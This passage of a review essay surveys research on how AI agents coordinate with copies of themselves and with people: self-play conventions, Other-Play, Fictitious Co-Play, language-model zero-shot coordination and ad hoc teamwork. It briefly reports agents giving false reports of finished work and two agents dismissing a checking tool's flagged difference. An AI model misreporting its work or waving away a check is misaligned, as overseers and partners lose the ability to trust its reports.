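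Predicting a partner's actions lowered the success rate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by between 2.1 and 7.1 points, probably because agents left a job undone when they wrongly predicted that their partner would do it. DeepSeek's success rate fell by 7.1 points when it had no other help and by 2.4 when it could also observe and share.

The assistant that built houses in *AssistanceZero* also predicted what its partner would do, and it did well, so this result may not count against intent inference in general. That assistant weighed many possible futures by their probability, whereas these agents wrote down a single guess and could see it when they chose their actions. They also had to fit the prediction and their reasoning into the same short output, which may have left less room for planning. I would conclude only that asking a language model to name its partner's next move is a poor way to use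 a prediction.

### Do the same abilities work with people?

Khatua and colleagues theorise that cooperation between agents and cooperation between an agent and a person rest on the same abilities. If so, cheap experiments with pairs of agents could stand in for expensive ones with people. None of the experiments in this section paired an agent with a live person, so none of them tests the idea directly:

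| Work | What the agent dealt with | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues | A language model playing the user | Checked and edited the instructions |
| *ThReadMed-QA* | A series of medical questions | Patients wrote the questions |
| Hernandez and Wilson | Another GPT-4o agent | Earlier results on similar puzzles |
| Khatua and colleagues | Another coding agent | Engineers wrote the features and tests |
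| Szlatincsán and colleagues | Another language-model agent, sometimes in the role of a human | No part in the tasks |

There is some evidence that communication problems between agents also arise between people and agents. Synthetic pilots that did not volunteer information slowed down the people in drone crews, and coding agents had similar trouble with each other when questions went unanswered or messages came late. Relying on a false report of finished work is as much a problem for a person as for an agent.

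But a human partner could make coordination easier or harder. An engineer who doubted a coding agent's report could open its files, stop it or take over the job. A person might also notice errors that two copies of one model may both miss. In one of the grid puzzles, a checking tool reported a remaining difference, but both GPT-4o agents agreed that the grids matched and blamed the tool, where a person might have looked again. However, people write shorter and vaguer messages than agents do, work more slowly, and change their minds.

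*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds four classic experiments on human teams for groups of agents. In one of them, each member can make one shape cheaply but has orders for other shapes, so the members have to trade. After every action, the researchers ask each agent how it sees the task and what it thinks its teammates intend, and calculate a grounding score from the answers. In the standard version of the trading task, agents running Llama 4 scored about 0.9 but earned less than 200 each, while agents running Claude 4.6 Sonnet scored about 0.8 and earned around 300. At least in this game, agents' own accounts of the situation are a poor guide to how well they work together.

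When an agent is paired with a copy of itself, its failures are a safer guide than its successes to how it will work with people. If it breaks promises to its copy, it will probably break them to a person, who may not notice. But smooth cooperation with the copy may depend on shared habits that a person will not have.

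## Why do agents that play well with copies of themselves fail with people?

Two people who meet in a narrow corridor can pass if both keep to their left or both keep to their right. If one keeps left and the other right, they end up face to face. Keeping left is a convention, one of several equally good ways to coordinate that work only if both partners follow them. An agent that trains with copies of itself always has a partner with the same conventions, so training does not push it to drop arbitrary ones.

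### Left or right

The corridor is a game with two choices for each player. Both earn one point if their choices match and nothing if they don't:

| | Partner keeps left | Partner keeps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent keeps left** | 1 | 0 |
| **Agent keeps right** | 0 | 1 |

Suppose an agent keeps left with probability $p$ and trains with a copy that does the same. The two match with probability

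$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This is lowest when $p$ is one half, and it rises to one as $p$ approaches either zero or one. Training usually starts with $p$ near one half. If the agent happens to keep left slightly more often, its copy does too, which makes keeping left more rewarding, so the agent shifts further in that direction. Depending on chance, it ends up always keeping left or always keeping right.

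Either way, the agent scores a perfect 1 with its copy. But two agents from separate training runs match only half the time, so their average score is 0.5. To put this in symbols, let one run produce a policy for each seat in the game, $\pi = (\pi_1, \pi_2)$, and let a second run produce $\pi' = (\pi'_1, \pi'_2)$. As before, $J$ is what a pair of policies can expect to earn. The self-play return and the cross-play return are

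$$J_{\text{SP}}(\pi) = J(\pi_1, \pi_2) \qquad\qquad J_{\text{XP}}(\pi, \pi') = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_1, \pi'_2) + J(\pi'_1, \pi_2)\right]$$

Self-play return measures how well agents from the same training run score together. To compute cross-play return, researchers pair agents from two different runs and average the scores over both assignments of agents to positions, then usually average again over many pairs of runs.

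The gap between how well agents play with the partners they trained with and how well they play with unfamiliar ones grows with the number of conventions available. In a task from *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026), four agents must each go to a different one of four destinations, which they can do in 24 ways. Agents from ordinary self-play scored 990 with the partners they trained with and 77 with partners from other training runs.

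Self-play also produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker, and those programs had no trouble with unfamiliar opponents. Carroll and colleagues explain the difference with two small examples. In the competitive one, the agent has planned for the worst, so an opponent's mistake can only help it. It picks a move that would earn 3 points against good play, and gets 7 when the opponent blunders. In the cooperative one, the agent aims for an outcome worth 8 points, but its plan depends on its partner also making the right move. The partner does something else, and both get 1, the worst possible result.

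### The first test in Overcooked

In 2019, Carroll and colleagues tested whether self-play agents would do badly with people in their version of Overcooked. They also tried training an agent with a model of a person as a remedy. They recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games for each kitchen, and used half of the recordings to train a program to predict what a person would do in each situation. This program was the agent's training partner. The agent started in self-play and gradually switched to the human model, because agents that began with a competent human model tended to let it do all the work.

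Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each with one of three types of agent. One had trained by self-play, one in a small population of agents that learned together, and one with the human model. The type of agent had a significant effect on the score ($F(2,224) = 6.49$, $p < 0.01$). The agent trained with the human model did better than the self-play agent ($p = 0.01$) and the agent from the population ($p < 0.01$). It scored highest in three kitchens and about the same as the better of the other two agents in the rest.

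The evidence against self-play was weaker than these figures suggest. Carroll and colleagues had left out 41 games in which the person was not cooperating, often apparently because they wanted to see what would make the agent break. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of statistical significance ($p = 0.06$).

Carroll and colleagues observed that the self-play agent in Asymmetric Advantages had learned to use only the top pot. It stood waiting for the person to deliver a soup from that pot while the person was filling the bottom one. In Coordination Ring, its strategy relied on both players going the same way round the loop. People went either way, and the agent kept colliding with them until they stepped aside. The researchers suspect that the gap was smaller with real people than with a simulated person because real people could learn to work around the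 agent.

They also considered another explanation for their result. The human model behaved erratically, so it may have helped only by exposing the agent to more varied situations, not by resembling people. They thought this unlikely but accepted that training on a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance. Several later methods have tried this without any human data.

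### Removing the arbitrary choices

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) starts with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten identical levers and score a point if they choose the same one. They can only guess, so they score 0.1 on average. Now suppose a match on one of the levers is worth only 0.9. The other nine are still indistinguishable, so strangers who choose among those match one time in nine and score about 0.11 on average. If both pull the 0.9 lever, they score 0.9. Self-play never settles on that lever, because an agent and its copy can learn to pull the same one of the other nine and score a full point.

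Other-Play changes the training so that the agent finds the odd lever. A symmetry is a way of relabelling a game that leaves its rules and rewards as they were, such as swapping two of the nine identical levers. If $\Phi$ is the set of all symmetries, Other-Play looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right]$$

where $\phi(\pi_2)$ is the partner's policy after a random relabelling. In practice, the agent and its copy each play in their own randomly relabelled version of the game. If the agent takes to pulling lever three, it finds its partner pulling lever seven or lever two. The lever that pays 0.9 is the only one that stays put. Other-Play can do nothing for the two people in the corridor, though, because left and right are perfectly symmetrical and there is no third option to fall back on.

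Hu and colleagues tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see one another's cards but not their own. Players give each other a limited number of hints about colours and numbers, and try to play the cards in order for up to 25 points. They rely heavily on conventions, which let a hint mean more than it literally says. One self-play agent hinted a certain colour to get its partner to discard its first card, but a partner from another training run took the same hint to mean that it should play its second. Hu and colleagues used the colours as the symmetry because they are interchangeable. They also tried adding a task in which the agent had to predict whether each of its cards was playable.

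| Training in Hanabi | Score with own partner | Score across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with the prediction task | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Other-Play with the prediction task | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Other-Play barely lowered the agents' scores with their own partners. Hu and colleagues then had 20 people from a board game club each play one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a strong self-play agent. The people averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent, and they lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the first and 85 per cent with the second.

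Other-Play requires the designer to know a game's symmetries, which are easy to identify for coloured cards but hard to identify in most real work. Relabelling also fails to remove some arbitrary conventions. One Other-Play agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". That convention stays the same when the colours are shuffled, and no new partner would guess it.

### Training with many partners

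Another approach leaves the conventions alone and teaches the agent to cope with lots of them. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, call their version Fictitious Co-Play. It has two stages:

- Build the partners. Thirty-two agents train separately by self-play and settle on different conventions. The researchers save each agent at three points: before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end.
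- Train the agent. A new agent plays with all 96 saved partners. These no longer learn, so the new agent has to adjust to them.

The saved partners are an easily obtained substitute for $P_H$, the unknown distribution of human policies. Freezing them helps preserve variety, because agents that all learn together tend to end up playing alike.

The half-trained partners turned out to be essential. Strouse and colleagues paired their agent with a program that imitated human players, and the two delivered 10.6 soups a game. An agent that had trained only with the 32 finished experts delivered 4.7 with the same program. With an untrained partner, the first agent delivered 8.6 soups and the second 1.0. Training only with experts, even ones with different habits, apparently prepares an agent poorly for a less skilled partner.

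In a study with 114 people, the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored higher than agents trained through self-play, in a population that learned together, or with a human model. People also preferred playing with it. This supports the explanation that training with varied partners helps whether or not they resemble people, which Carroll and colleagues had thought unlikely. But the human models were built from only five recorded games per kitchen, so the study may understate how much human data can help.

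People differ in how they coordinate. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) reports a study in which 25 people playing Coordination Ring followed several conventions. A single model trained to imitate them all might match none of them well. The study tested CoMeDi, a method that builds each new training partner to score badly with the existing ones, so that it has to find a different convention. CoMeDi's agent was the only one of four that scored higher with people than an expert human partner did.

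A population of training partners covers only the conventions that happen to arise in it, however many partners it has. In the study by Yu and colleagues, the agent that spoiled people's tomato soups with onions had trained by Fictitious Co-Play. In the task with four destinations, Fictitious Co-Play raised the score across runs only from 77 to 236. Kang and colleagues raised it to 957 by penalising training partners for entering certain states, so that each partner had to find a different way to do the task.

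Partners can also move differently while following the same strategy, as when two partners only carry onions but take different routes. Teiletche, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *POPGEN*, had a language model describe distinct styles of play and then write a program for each. They compared agents by their score with the unfamiliar partner they played worst with. In Overcooked, the agent trained with these programs averaged 31.2, against 11.2 for CoMeDi and zero for Fictitious Co-Play. The 31.2 is imprecise because its standard deviation across five runs was 44.6. The unfamiliar partners were also scripts, not people.

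### Varying the kitchen as well

Most of this research trains an agent in the same kitchen where it later meets new partners. Carroll and colleagues had suggested training one agent for arbitrary kitchens, because it might then need more general ways of coordinating, closer to those people use. In 2025, Kunal Jha and colleagues did this with self-play. According to Zhang and colleagues, Jha's team found that training in varied kitchens was enough to help an agent work with people, even though its only training partner was itself. A habit such as always using the top pot helps little if the next kitchen has its pots somewhere else.

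Training in varied environments does not remove every arbitrary choice. Zhang and colleagues show this with a simple foraging task in which two agents have to reach one of two goals and stay there together. As in the corridor game, the pair has to settle on one option, wherever the goals are. Agents trained by self-play with many different goal positions could handle new positions, but their scores dropped with new partners. Jha and colleagues had tried varying partners and environments together, but got poor results with standard models.

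Zhang and colleagues made the combination work in November 2026. In the first stage, they train several agents separately by self-play across a large set of computer-generated kitchens, and save each one early, midway and late in training. These partners still develop different conventions. In one spot in Coordination Ring, some prefer to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. In the second stage, a new agent trains with the frozen partners, again across many kitchens. If $m$ is a kitchen drawn from the set $\mathcal{M}$ and $\pi_1$ a partner drawn from the population $\mathcal{P}$, the new agent's policy $\pi_2$ maximises

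$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M},\ \pi_1 \sim \mathcal{P}}\left[J_m(\pi_1, \pi_2)\right] - \lambda L_{\text{pred}}$$

$J_m$ is the expected score in kitchen $m$, $L_{\text{pred}}$ is the agent's error in predicting the next state of the game, and $\lambda$ sets how much that error counts. Having to predict the next state pushes the agent to anticipate its partner's moves, and scores across runs fell without this term. In the foraging task, with new goals and a new partner, the full method scored about twice as much as self-play in varied environments.

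They then recruited 73 people. Each person was assigned one kitchen, either Counter Circuit or Coordination Ring, and played with six agents in random order for 200 time steps each. Four of the agents came from methods that train in a single kitchen, including Fictitious Co-Play and CoMeDi. The fifth had trained by self-play across kitchens, as in Jha and colleagues' work, and the sixth used the new method. The sixth scored significantly higher than each of the others in both kitchens. People also rated it as more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in their way.

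The result is more impressive because the new agent had never trained in either kitchen, while the four single-kitchen agents had trained in the kitchen where they played. But the evidence is limited to two small kitchens and one short game per agent. Training also takes a lot of computation, at three billion time steps for each agent.

### Language models choose conventions too

A language model can play a game without training on it first, because it can read the rules. It has also learned a great many human associations, which people use to coordinate, even with strangers. For example, two friends who lose each other in New York might both head for the same famous landmark. Other-Play is designed to ignore labels that carry such associations.

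*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can use these associations and recognise when there are none to use. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch a light on or leave it off without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. She can also end the game and take 1 point. If the two have agreed what the light means, they can use it to earn the full 10. Without an agreement, a guess based on the light is right half the time and earns nothing on average, so strangers should remove the wall and finish with 5.

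Most of the models used the light. Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was no inherent reason to prefer either meaning, then chose "on" for cat. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took "on" to mean dog because that was the "natural convention". Some models playing Alice turned the light on no matter which animal they saw, which gave Bob no information.

When Hayler and colleagues told the models that their partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 did worse, even though two copies might be expected to find the same convention natural. Without this information, it removed the wall about 75 per cent of the time. With it, it did so about 5 per cent of the time and otherwise turned the light on for both animals. It behaved as if it shared a convention with its copy, although it had no consistent one.

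Labels did sometimes help. In a similar game with the letters A and C and the numbers 1 and 2, nearly all models that wrote their policies as code matched A with 1 and C with 2. In the cat and dog game, some used alphabetical order in the same way, but that rule fails if the partner reads the instructions in German, where dog (*Hund*) comes before cat (*Katze*). A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions led models to remove the wall consistently. In other games, the same instruction kept them from forming a convention even when they had the chance.

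Newer models gave mixed results on the cat and dog game. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, while GPT-5.6 Sol removed it far less often than GPT-5.2 had.

### Policies written as code

In November 2026, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues reported different results in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*. They gave newer models two hours to write a program that plays a game. The model could run its program against itself, study the results and revise it. They told the model that the finished program would play with partners written independently, and that a high score in self-play was not the aim. Each run started from scratch, with differently worded instructions and no access to the other runs. The finished program then played without the model's help.

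One of the tests was Overcooked V2, a harder version of the kitchen game in which the required recipe changes and not every player can see it. A correct soup earns 20 points and a wrong one loses 20. In the layouts called Grounded Coordination, a button reveals the recipe for 5 points. Partners who share a secret code could save the 5 points by signalling the recipe through their movements, so the choice is much like the one between the light and the wall. These are the scores for the simpler of those two layouts:

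| Method | Score with own partner | Score across runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 154 | −55 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 | 46 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 149 | 129 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 139 | 130 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 137 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 134 | 134 |

Agents trained by ordinary self-play score highest with their own partners and lowest with partners from other training runs, where they lose more points than they earn. GPT-6 Astra's programs score 16 points lower than self-play with their own partners, but their scores barely drop when they change partners. The coding agents had the best scores across runs on all six layouts that Chirra and colleagues tested, though sometimes by a smaller margin. On one layout, Claude Opus 5's programs fell from 209 with their own partners to 120 with partners from other runs. Programs written by different models also worked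 together, and the best pairs combined GPT-6 Astra's programs with Claude Fable 5.1's.

These results differ from the failures that Hayler and colleagues found partly because the models could test and revise their programs. Revision improved scores across runs in all 30 comparisons with a model's first attempt. But better models also explain much of the difference. When GPT-6 Astra had to write its program in a single attempt, as the older models had, it still beat the strongest conventional method in nine of ten environments.

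Greater ability alone does not solve the problem. When Chirra and colleagues asked instead for the highest possible self-play score, the more capable models produced programs whose scores differed more between their own partners and others. These models were better both at exploiting private conventions when that raised the score and at avoiding them when asked to.

The models' original training data may have described these kitchens, but GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six layouts. Its programs also did well in two new layouts, scoring 66 and 77 across runs, against 31 and 36 for ordinary self-play. Models trained on much of the same text may still share associations that help their programs agree, as they do for people.

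### Agreeing with yourself and agreeing with people

As a quick first test, researchers pair agents from separate training runs of the same algorithm and score how well they play together. If one run produces an agent that always keeps left and another produces one that always keeps right, a person with a fixed habit can get past only one of them. An algorithm that fails this test therefore can't be relied on to produce agents that work well with people. One exception is an algorithm whose agents always wait for their partner to choose a side. Two of these agents would get stuck facing each other, but either would suit a decisive person very well.

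Agents can pass the test and still fail with people, because separate runs of an algorithm share a design and so can share conventions that people don't have. Suppose an algorithm breaks ties by picking the first option in its list, and "left" comes first. Agents from every run will keep left and score perfectly with each other, but they will all fail in a building where people keep right.

Hanabi provides a clear case. Many keen players follow the H-group conventions, a written system that says, for example, that a hint of "five" can protect a five the partner would otherwise discard. Chirra and colleagues tested agents with bots that had trained on more than 147,000 games played by people, and with a bot that follows the H-group rules:

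| Agent | Across its own runs | With bots trained on human games | With the H-group bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play with added randomness | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions given | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, H-group conventions given | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid of GPT-6 Astra's code and self-play | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

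The first agent is nearly perfect across its own runs but close to useless with the H-group bot. Off-belief learning, which discourages agents from reading hidden meanings into a partner's moves, does well with the bots trained on human games but scores only slightly higher than the first agent with the H-group bot. Claude Fable 5.1's programs are weaker across their own runs but far more compatible with human conventions, especially after the model reads the rules. Reading them slightly lowered its score with the bots trained on human games, possibly because the people in those games did not all follow the H-group system.

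The hybrid is a neural network trained by self-play, with a penalty for departing from the moves that GPT-6 Astra's program would make. It gets its conventions from the program and its skill from self-play. Paired with the H-group bot, the hybrid scored higher than the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself.

No live person played with any of these agents. A bot that follows a rule book applies it every time, while people forget conventions, half-learn them or drop them mid-game. People also adjust to a partner in ways that a fixed bot can't. Chirra and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of safe or effective coordination with people in real settings. In the older experiment at the board game club, the self-play agent that Hu and colleagues chose had done well on the usual test, averaging 20.99 with partners from other runs, but it scored only 9.15 with people.

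## Can an agent adapt to a partner whose policy it does not know?

An agent trained with many kinds of partner may still learn one compromise policy and use it with everyone. It could instead watch a new partner for a while, work out how they play and change its own policy to suit them. This idea belongs to the field of ad hoc teamwork, which *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho and colleagues, 2022) describes as designing agents that can collaborate with new teammates without prior coordination. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) traces the field to a 2005 paper by Bowling and McCracken. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) challenged researchers to build agents for teams that cannot plan a strategy in advance. Tambe's helicopter pilots could not have joined such a team, because they relied on every member following the same rules.

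### The bait and the shooter

Ni and colleagues studied this question in Team Space Fortress, a game for two players who cooperate but cannot talk to each other. A shielded fortress rotates at the centre of the screen and fires at the first spaceship to enter the zone around it. While it fires, the back of its shield opens. One player, the bait, flies in to draw its fire, and the other, the shooter, gets behind the fortress and hits it through the gap. A ship is destroyed if it touches a missile, the fortress or the edge of the map. The score is the number of fortresses the pair destroy in a one-minute game.

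The longer the bait stays in the zone, the more chances the shooter gets and the more likely the bait is to die. Players strike this balance differently, and a shooter that suits a bold bait may be useless with a cautious one. Ni and colleagues' agent deals with this in four steps:

1. Build a library of policies. It holds nine baits, B1 to B9, and seven shooters, S1 to S7. Seven of the baits learned from a reward for staying alive inside the zone, while B8 and B9 learned from rewards that favour aggressive and defensive play. S4 to S7 follow a written rule that keeps them on the opposite side of the fortress from the bait. S1 to S3 learned to steer by trial and error.
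2. Have every bait play with every shooter, and record the average score of each of the 63 pairs.
3. During a game with a person, compare the person's recent actions with each stored policy for the same role.
4. Find the closest match, look up its best partner in the table of scores, and play that partner's policy from the next frame.

The comparison uses the average log-probability of the person's actions under a stored policy $\pi_A$:

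$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_A(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the situation in frame $t$, $a_t$ is the person's action in that frame, and $T$ is the number of recent frames that the agent considers. Suppose B3 assigns probability 0.5 to each of the person's actions, and B9 assigns 0.4. B3 then scores −0.69 and B9 scores −0.92, so B3 is the closer match. The policy with the highest score is also the most probable one under Bayes' rule, if every stored policy was equally likely before those frames.

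This method assumes that someone who plays like B3 will do well with the same partners as B3. It does not require the person to be rational or to have a goal the agent can identify.

### When switching pays

These are some of the scores from Ni and colleagues' table, in fortresses destroyed per minute:

| Bait | S2 | S3 | S4 | S6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B3 | 6.7 | 5.8 | 8.0 | 8.2 |
| B8 | 5.3 | 5.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |
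| B9 | 5.7 | 5.5 | 2.3 | 2.1 |

Suppose a person playing bait is equally likely to resemble B3 or B9. If the agent has to choose one shooter and keep it, S2 is the best of the seven, with an average of 6.2. An agent that always identifies the person correctly would play S6 with B3 and S2 with B9, and average 6.95. One that always gets it wrong would average 4.4. If the agent is right with probability $q$ whichever bait it meets, its average is

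$$4.4 + 2.55q$$

This exceeds 6.2 only if $q$ is above about 0.71. An agent that identifies its partner correctly two times in three, well above chance, would do better to ignore what it has learned and play S2 throughout.

The two possible mistakes also differ in size. Playing S2 with someone who resembles B3 loses 1.5 fortresses a minute, while playing S6 with someone who resembles B9 loses 3.6. An agent that weighed these losses would stay with S2 until it was at least 71 per cent sure that the person resembled B3. Ni and colleagues' agent instead switches to the policy paired with the closest match, however narrow the margin.

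### What happened with people

Pairs of stored policies scored more than twice as much as pairs of people had in an earlier experiment, but this comparison probably exaggerates the difference in skill. Li, Ni and colleagues explained in *Individualized Mutual Adaptation in Human-Agent Teams* (2021) that the ships in the first human experiment had no friction, which made them very difficult to control, so its results are not directly comparable with later ones.

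Before testing the adaptive agent, Ni and colleagues checked whether scores between agents could predict how well people would do with those agents. They paired 54 people with fixed policies from the library and measured how closely each person played like the ideal partner for their agent. People who were closer to the ideal scored higher, with a correlation of 0.636 among those playing bait and 0.834 among those playing shooter. For shooters, closeness to the ideal accounts for about 70 per cent of the variation in team scores. Some of this may be ordinary skill, since a good player may resemble all the trained agents more than a beginner does, and would score higher with any partner.

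The adaptive agent did less well than these correlations might suggest. In a pilot experiment, 47 people played with the two best fixed policies and with three versions of the adaptive agent, which considered the last 150, 400 or 800 frames (5, 13 or 27 seconds). The adaptive versions scored slightly higher, but the difference was not statistically significant. Versions with a longer record tended to do better, presumably because they misidentified people's policies less often. But a longer record also contains more behaviour that the person has since abandoned. In one game, a person's play matched different stored policies from one attack on the fortress to the next.

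Li and colleagues then ran a larger experiment. They expanded the library to 13 baits and 11 shooters, some of which had learned partly by imitating people, and had the agent change policy only between games. They divided 134 people into three groups, each of which played 15 games, and kept usable data from 71 of them:

- Adaptive: the agent chose the best partner for the way the person had played in the previous game.
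- Fixed: the agent kept one randomly chosen policy throughout, so only the person could adapt.
- Random: the agent changed to a random policy for every game, so the person had no steady partner to adapt to.

Among people playing shooter, the adaptive agent's teams scored 42.3 per cent higher than the random agent's, but not significantly higher than the fixed agent's over the ten games that counted ($p = 0.12$). The adaptive teams were ahead of both other groups in games six to eight, but people with a fixed partner then learned to work with it and caught up. Li and colleagues found the early lead by comparing different stretches of the experiment afterwards, so it needs to be replicated. Still, an adaptive agent could plausibly offer a quicker start with a stranger. If the same person and agent will work together for months, the person may do most of the adapting anyway.

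Among people playing bait, the three groups did about equally well. The agent classified nearly all of these people as the same type, B8, and so played a single policy about 90 per cent of the time. Either human baits play alike or the library lacked the policies needed to tell them apart.

### Modelling the person or matching a type

An agent can also build a model of the person and update it during play. Natarajan, Xue and colleagues did this in *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (2024), using a game where a person steers a robot across a frozen lake. The person and the robot both have partial and sometimes mistaken information about which squares are slippery. The robot can carry out the person's move, block it or make a different one, and the person can accept or resist its choice.

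The robot estimates how likely the person is to go along with it. In the simplest version of such an estimate, the robot begins with no opinion, and after the person has accepted $k$ of $n$ interventions it puts the probability that they will accept the next one at

$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Someone who has accepted three out of four gets an estimate of 0.67. The robot uses its estimate to simulate how the person would respond to each possible action, then chooses the one with the best expected result.

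Natarajan and colleagues first tested fixed styles of intervention with 30 people. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, but most people liked that style least. They preferred a robot that blocked a move and explained why, although the explanations did not raise scores. In a second study, with 28 people, teams with an adaptive robot scored significantly higher than teams whose robot followed a fixed rule for when to intervene. Of the people included in the analysis, 68 per cent liked the adaptive robot best. The adaptive robot also planned further ahead, which may explain some of its advantage. In simulations, however, it outperformed a version that planned ahead without a model of the person.

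The frozen-lake robot can adapt to almost anyone, but only to their willingness to comply, and it needs a simulator of the task to plan. A library can cover many ways of playing, but only those someone has thought to include. Libraries also require much more testing as a task gains roles. Nine baits and seven shooters make 63 pairs to test, and a third role with eight policies would make 504 teams. If either player can do any job, the table becomes much harder to build because there are no separate roles to fill.

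A type also has to allow for variety among the people in it. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) considers agents that infer a partner's abilities by comparing the partner's behaviour with a single simulated example for each set of abilities. In Overcooked, people with the same abilities may do the same task in quite different ways, which makes a single example unreliable. The researchers recorded 15 people playing 15 games each to test a version of the method designed for this variety.

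### Partners who change strategy

*Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) replaces the hand-built library with strategies learned from recordings of many agents playing together. In its method, called TALENTS, a neural network learns to compress a stretch of play into a few numbers from which it can predict the player's next moves. The program then groups similar stretches into clusters, each representing a strategy. The network can generate new partners from each cluster, and the agent trains with these partners and is told which cluster each one comes from.

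When the agent meets a stranger, it has to work out the cluster for itself. It gives each strategy $c$ a weight $w_c$, and after every move it updates the weights in two steps:

$$\tilde{w}_c = \frac{w_c\, p_c^{\eta}}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j^{\eta}} \qquad\qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde{w}_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability that strategy $c$ assigned to the move the partner actually made, $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change, and $K$ is the number of strategies. With $\eta = 1$, the left-hand step is Bayes' rule. The right-hand step, known as fixed share, divides a small fraction $\alpha$ of the total weight equally among all the strategies, so no strategy's weight falls close to zero.

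Suppose there are two strategies, with $\eta = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.02$, and the strategy in use always gives the partner's move twice the probability that the other does. The partner follows one strategy for 100 moves and then changes to the other. An agent using fixed share changes its guess after six more moves, whereas one using Bayes' rule alone would need more than 100. In a simulated test, the researchers replaced the partner halfway through a game. The agent with fixed share adjusted, but a version without it could not and earned less in the second half.

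The researchers then had 119 people play four-minute games in a version of Overcooked with two recipes and time limits on orders. Teams with the TALENTS agent scored significantly higher than teams with either of two agents that had trained with varied partners but did not identify strategies during play. People also rated TALENTS above the simpler of those two agents for fluency and trust. The method shares the basic limitation of a hand-built library, since the agent can respond well only to people who play somewhat like its training partners. TALENTS also did worse than the simpler agent in simulated games in the kitchen where neither chef can serve a soup alone.

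*CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) does not use explicit partner types. Its agent is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models. It uses recordings of the last five games with the current partner to predict the best response to that partner. It learned from 36 artificial partners, each with a hidden preference such as avoiding dishes, and from agents trained to complement each of them. The network does not change during play. When the researchers swapped one artificial partner for another with a different preference, the agent recovered its usual score within six games. It performed worse when given more than five past games, probably because the older ones no longer reflected the partner's behavior.

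In a study with 36 people in Coordination Ring, each person played eight consecutive games with each of four agents:

| Agent | Average score with artificial partners | Average score with people |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' agent | 38.3 | 63.5 |
| Trained with partners chosen for variety | 40.3 | 53.0 |
| Imitation of the complementary agents | 26.2 | 51.0 |
| Trained with partners that have hidden preferences | 41.1 | 40.5 |

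Half of the participants chose Wang and colleagues' agent as the best partner. The agents rank very differently in the two columns, though the scores may not be on the same scale. The agent that did best with artificial partners in this kitchen did worst with people. One difference is that the artificial partners kept to a single policy for all 50 games, while people could change theirs in response to the agent.

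### Adapting to someone who is adapting

Suppose the two people in the corridor meet there every day. If one always keeps left, the other can learn to keep left too. But suppose each chooses the side the other used the day before. If one kept left and the other right on Monday, they swap sides on Tuesday and collide again, as they do every day after that. This method works with a partner who stays the same, but fails here because both people use it. Researchers call the general situation, in which both partners adapt to each other, mutual adaptation. An agent that treats the person's policy as fixed fails to account for how that policy changes in response to the agent's own actions.

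Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, prove that this problem has no general solution. In their example, Alice and Bob play a simple game repeatedly. Each round, the pair earn 2 points if both choose the first option or both choose the second, nothing if one chooses the first and the other the second, and 1 point if Bob chooses a safe third option. One kind of Bob chooses the first option until Alice fails to, then chooses the third forever. Another kind does the same with the second option. Alice could earn 2 points a round with either if she knew which one she was playing with, but she has to guess, and a wrong guess leaves her with 1 point a round from then on. The best average she can guarantee is 1.5 points a round.

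People are rarely that unforgiving, so Loftin and Oliehoek also consider partners who always adapt eventually. For example, Bob might respond to whichever option Alice has chosen most often so far. After 100 rounds of the first option, she would have to choose the second more than 100 times before he switched. If she gave up after 50, she would wrongly conclude that he would never switch. Loftin and Oliehoek prove that in some games, whatever learning method Alice uses, there is a forgiving Bob with whom she does worse on average than if she had always chosen the best single option. This Bob keeps increasing how long she must persist before he adapts.

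The proof covers every possible Bob, including ones built to defeat Alice's particular method, which people are not. A designer therefore has to assume something about how people adapt, but the assumption may be mild.

### Learning to lead

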